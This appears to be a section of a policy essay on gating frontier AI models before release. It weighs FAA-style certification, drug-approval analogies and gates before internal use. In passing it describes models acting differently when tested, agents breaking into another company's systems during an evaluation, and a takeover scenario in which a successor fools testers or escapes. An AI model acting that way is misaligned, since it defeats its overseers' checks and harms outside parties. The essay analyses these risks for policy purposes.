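Amodei bases his proposed gatekeeper on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. He sees AI models, like aircraft, as essential to a modern economy but able to kill many people if designed or operated badly. A qualified outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Either a public agency or private testers under government inspection could do the testing.

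Aviation is an encouraging precedent because a regulator can keep a new aircraft on the ground and the industry still sells aircraft. Williams and Scurrell point out that aviation regulators don't simply accept a manufacturer's assurances, and that they keep checking airworthiness throughout an aircraft's life. Combining certification with later monitoring answers part of Stoica's objection.

But AI models differ from aircraft in ways that make a regulator's job harder. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, while a model may be out of date in ten weeks. Engineers understand metal fatigue better than they understand how models fail, and a model, unlike a wing, may behave better because it is being tested. The FAA has also made serious mistakes. It left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An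 AI regulator that depended on developers for its expertise could repeat that error.

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that have made approval regulation work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product, a particular molecule. It knows most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as liver damage, and has statistical methods for measuring them. It can also see when a company runs a trial, and a company would struggle to develop and sell a drug in secret. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. A "model" may be a family of checkpoints with changing tools and safeguards, some of its dangers are unknown, and a company can develop and use it without outsiders noticing. But Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work better in an industry with few firms, and there are only about five frontier developers.

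Amodei acknowledges several weaknesses. Regulators often lack the information to decide well, and a technology's effects may become clear only once they are hard to manage. Anthropic has seen a version of this in its own safety policy. With a rigid list of requirements, he writes, the least important ones can take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the largest risks aren't on the list. A company can correct its policy in weeks, but Congress can take years to amend a law. He also thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

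The tests are another weak point. In her commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan observes that no accepted way exists to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. Amodei's list includes nearly the same two dangers. A regulator could start with hacking and biological weapons, where tests are further along, but it would have little basis for blocking a model over the dangers that worry many safety researchers most.

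Money could partly solve the staffing problem. If each of the five developers needed 172 days of testing a year, as in the earlier screening example, the total would be 860 days, or three and a half teams working all year. The regulator would need more teams than that because releases come in clusters, but the number is manageable. Khan suggests that with so few developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Anthropic acknowledged in its framework that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

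Fairness may be harder to secure. According to Williams and Scurrell, no independent evaluator could contest the government's decisions to restrict a frontier model in mid-2026 and later let it return. A judge also ruled that the government had illegally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the same government might use a safety gate to punish a company it dislikes.

Companies could misuse a gate as well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Khan warns that compulsory audits and evaluations could be a toll on any startup trying to reach the frontier. She also objects to OpenAI's proposal that CAISI develop its methods with the companies it will measure, because a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the companies that know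 most about the technology.

Legal limits would reduce these risks. Anthropic proposes that the regulator hold equally capable models to the same standard, and that developers have a fast way to challenge its decisions in court. Emergency restrictions would lapse if a court did not uphold them. Khan would have the regulator consult the public and give reasons before it changes a binding rule. Such procedures would slow the regulator, but they would make it harder for a president or a large company to control the gate.

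The Pentagon's operational test office is already a gatekeeper for major weapons. It is independent enough for that role, but Hegseth has halved its staff.

### Danger before release

Some AI safety researchers, including METR in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), object that a gate before public release comes too late. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars, which mostly endanger people once customers drive them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it in secret, and the model may pursue aims that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, which confirmed that serious harm can come before release.

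METR also points out that training is harder to reverse than deployment. A company can end misuse by customers by closing public access, and internal misuse by stopping internal use, but someone can steal a trained model for as long as its weights exist. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and not to build models that their protections can't handle. It also wants them to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, at the latest. The Centre for Future Generations goes further and asks governments to define which systems are too risky to develop at all.

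This is an objection to relying only on a gate before release. METR wrote in the same article that testing before deployment is probably necessary, because it can prevent harms such as cybercrime by customers.

In mid-2026, an author at the AI Futures Project made a more radical objection in AI Futures Notes, arguing that delaying public release may do more harm than good unless the company also slows development and internal use. An AI takeover might begin, on this account, when a company uses a model internally for AI research and that model helps to build a more capable successor. If the first model has hidden aims, or serves only a few people, it can pass those aims on. By the time the successor is ready for public release, it may be able to fool its testers, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. On this argument, a gate before public release would come at the wrong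 time. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, an AI takes over research and builds a misaligned successor in late 2027, but the catastrophe comes only in 2030.

Delaying public release also does harm by widening the gap between when a company's staff get a model and when the public does. Suppose staff normally get each model one month before the public. If a new law adds a two-month review before public release, the gap grows to three months. If the review comes before internal use, the gap stays at one month, though everyone gets the model later. A wider gap leaves the public and most officials less aware of what AI can do, gives more power to the few people with access, and keeps the best tools from outside safety researchers and people who defend against attacks. The author thinks early access for selected partners would solve only some of these problems.

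The post's example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began to use internally on 24 February 2026. The post puts the delay at four months "and counting", and argues that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it. But the public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after internal use began, although the US government then interrupted its release. Anthropic had used some of that time to build safeguards against hacking, so the delay was not simply wasted.

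The post is tentative and gives several reasons why it might be wrong. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Releasing a model publicly helps rival developers with their own research, which the author thinks may be the biggest drawback of release. And a rule that at first covers only public release might later be extended to internal use. The author still thinks the benefits of public release probably outweigh the drawbacks.

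Lawmakers often write rules that apply when a model is released. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House bill, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, with an exception for developing and evaluating the model. A gate that applied only when a company "deployed" a model in this sense would not stop the company's own staff from using the model as soon as it was trained.

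### Which gates survive the objections

A gate before a particular high-stakes use withstands the objections best. Testers know the task and the users, so Stoica's point about endless possible settings has much less force, and someone can set an acceptable failure rate in advance. The gate also leaves the model available to the public and to the company's own staff, so it doesn't widen the gap that worries the AI Futures author. Wartime urgency remains a real objection, but an emergency waiver would meet it if the official who signed it had to report it to Congress. The shortage of testers is a more serious problem, because a gate without enough staff leads to long delays or routine waivers.

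A gate before internal use addresses most of the safety researchers' objection. It can stop a flawed model from helping to build its successor, and it doesn't widen the gap between the company and the public. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't easily see whether a company complies, so it would depend on embedded evaluators or a way to register each checkpoint. Because developers also learn about a model by using it, the gate should allow limited, closely monitored use and block only wide access and use in AI research. The gate can't prevent theft, which requires better security, or harm during training, which requires a decision before training starts.

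A mandatory gate before public release is harder to defend on its own. The case is good for hacking and biological weapons, where testers can find a dangerous ability and attack the safeguards before criminals have access. It is weak for loss of control, unless the company faces a gate at least as strict before it uses the model internally. The gate also needs a regulator with enough staff to finish on time, an exemption for minor updates, and early access for people who defend computer systems. No gate before release will be enough for harms that appear only after months of use, so the regulator would also need the power to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale.
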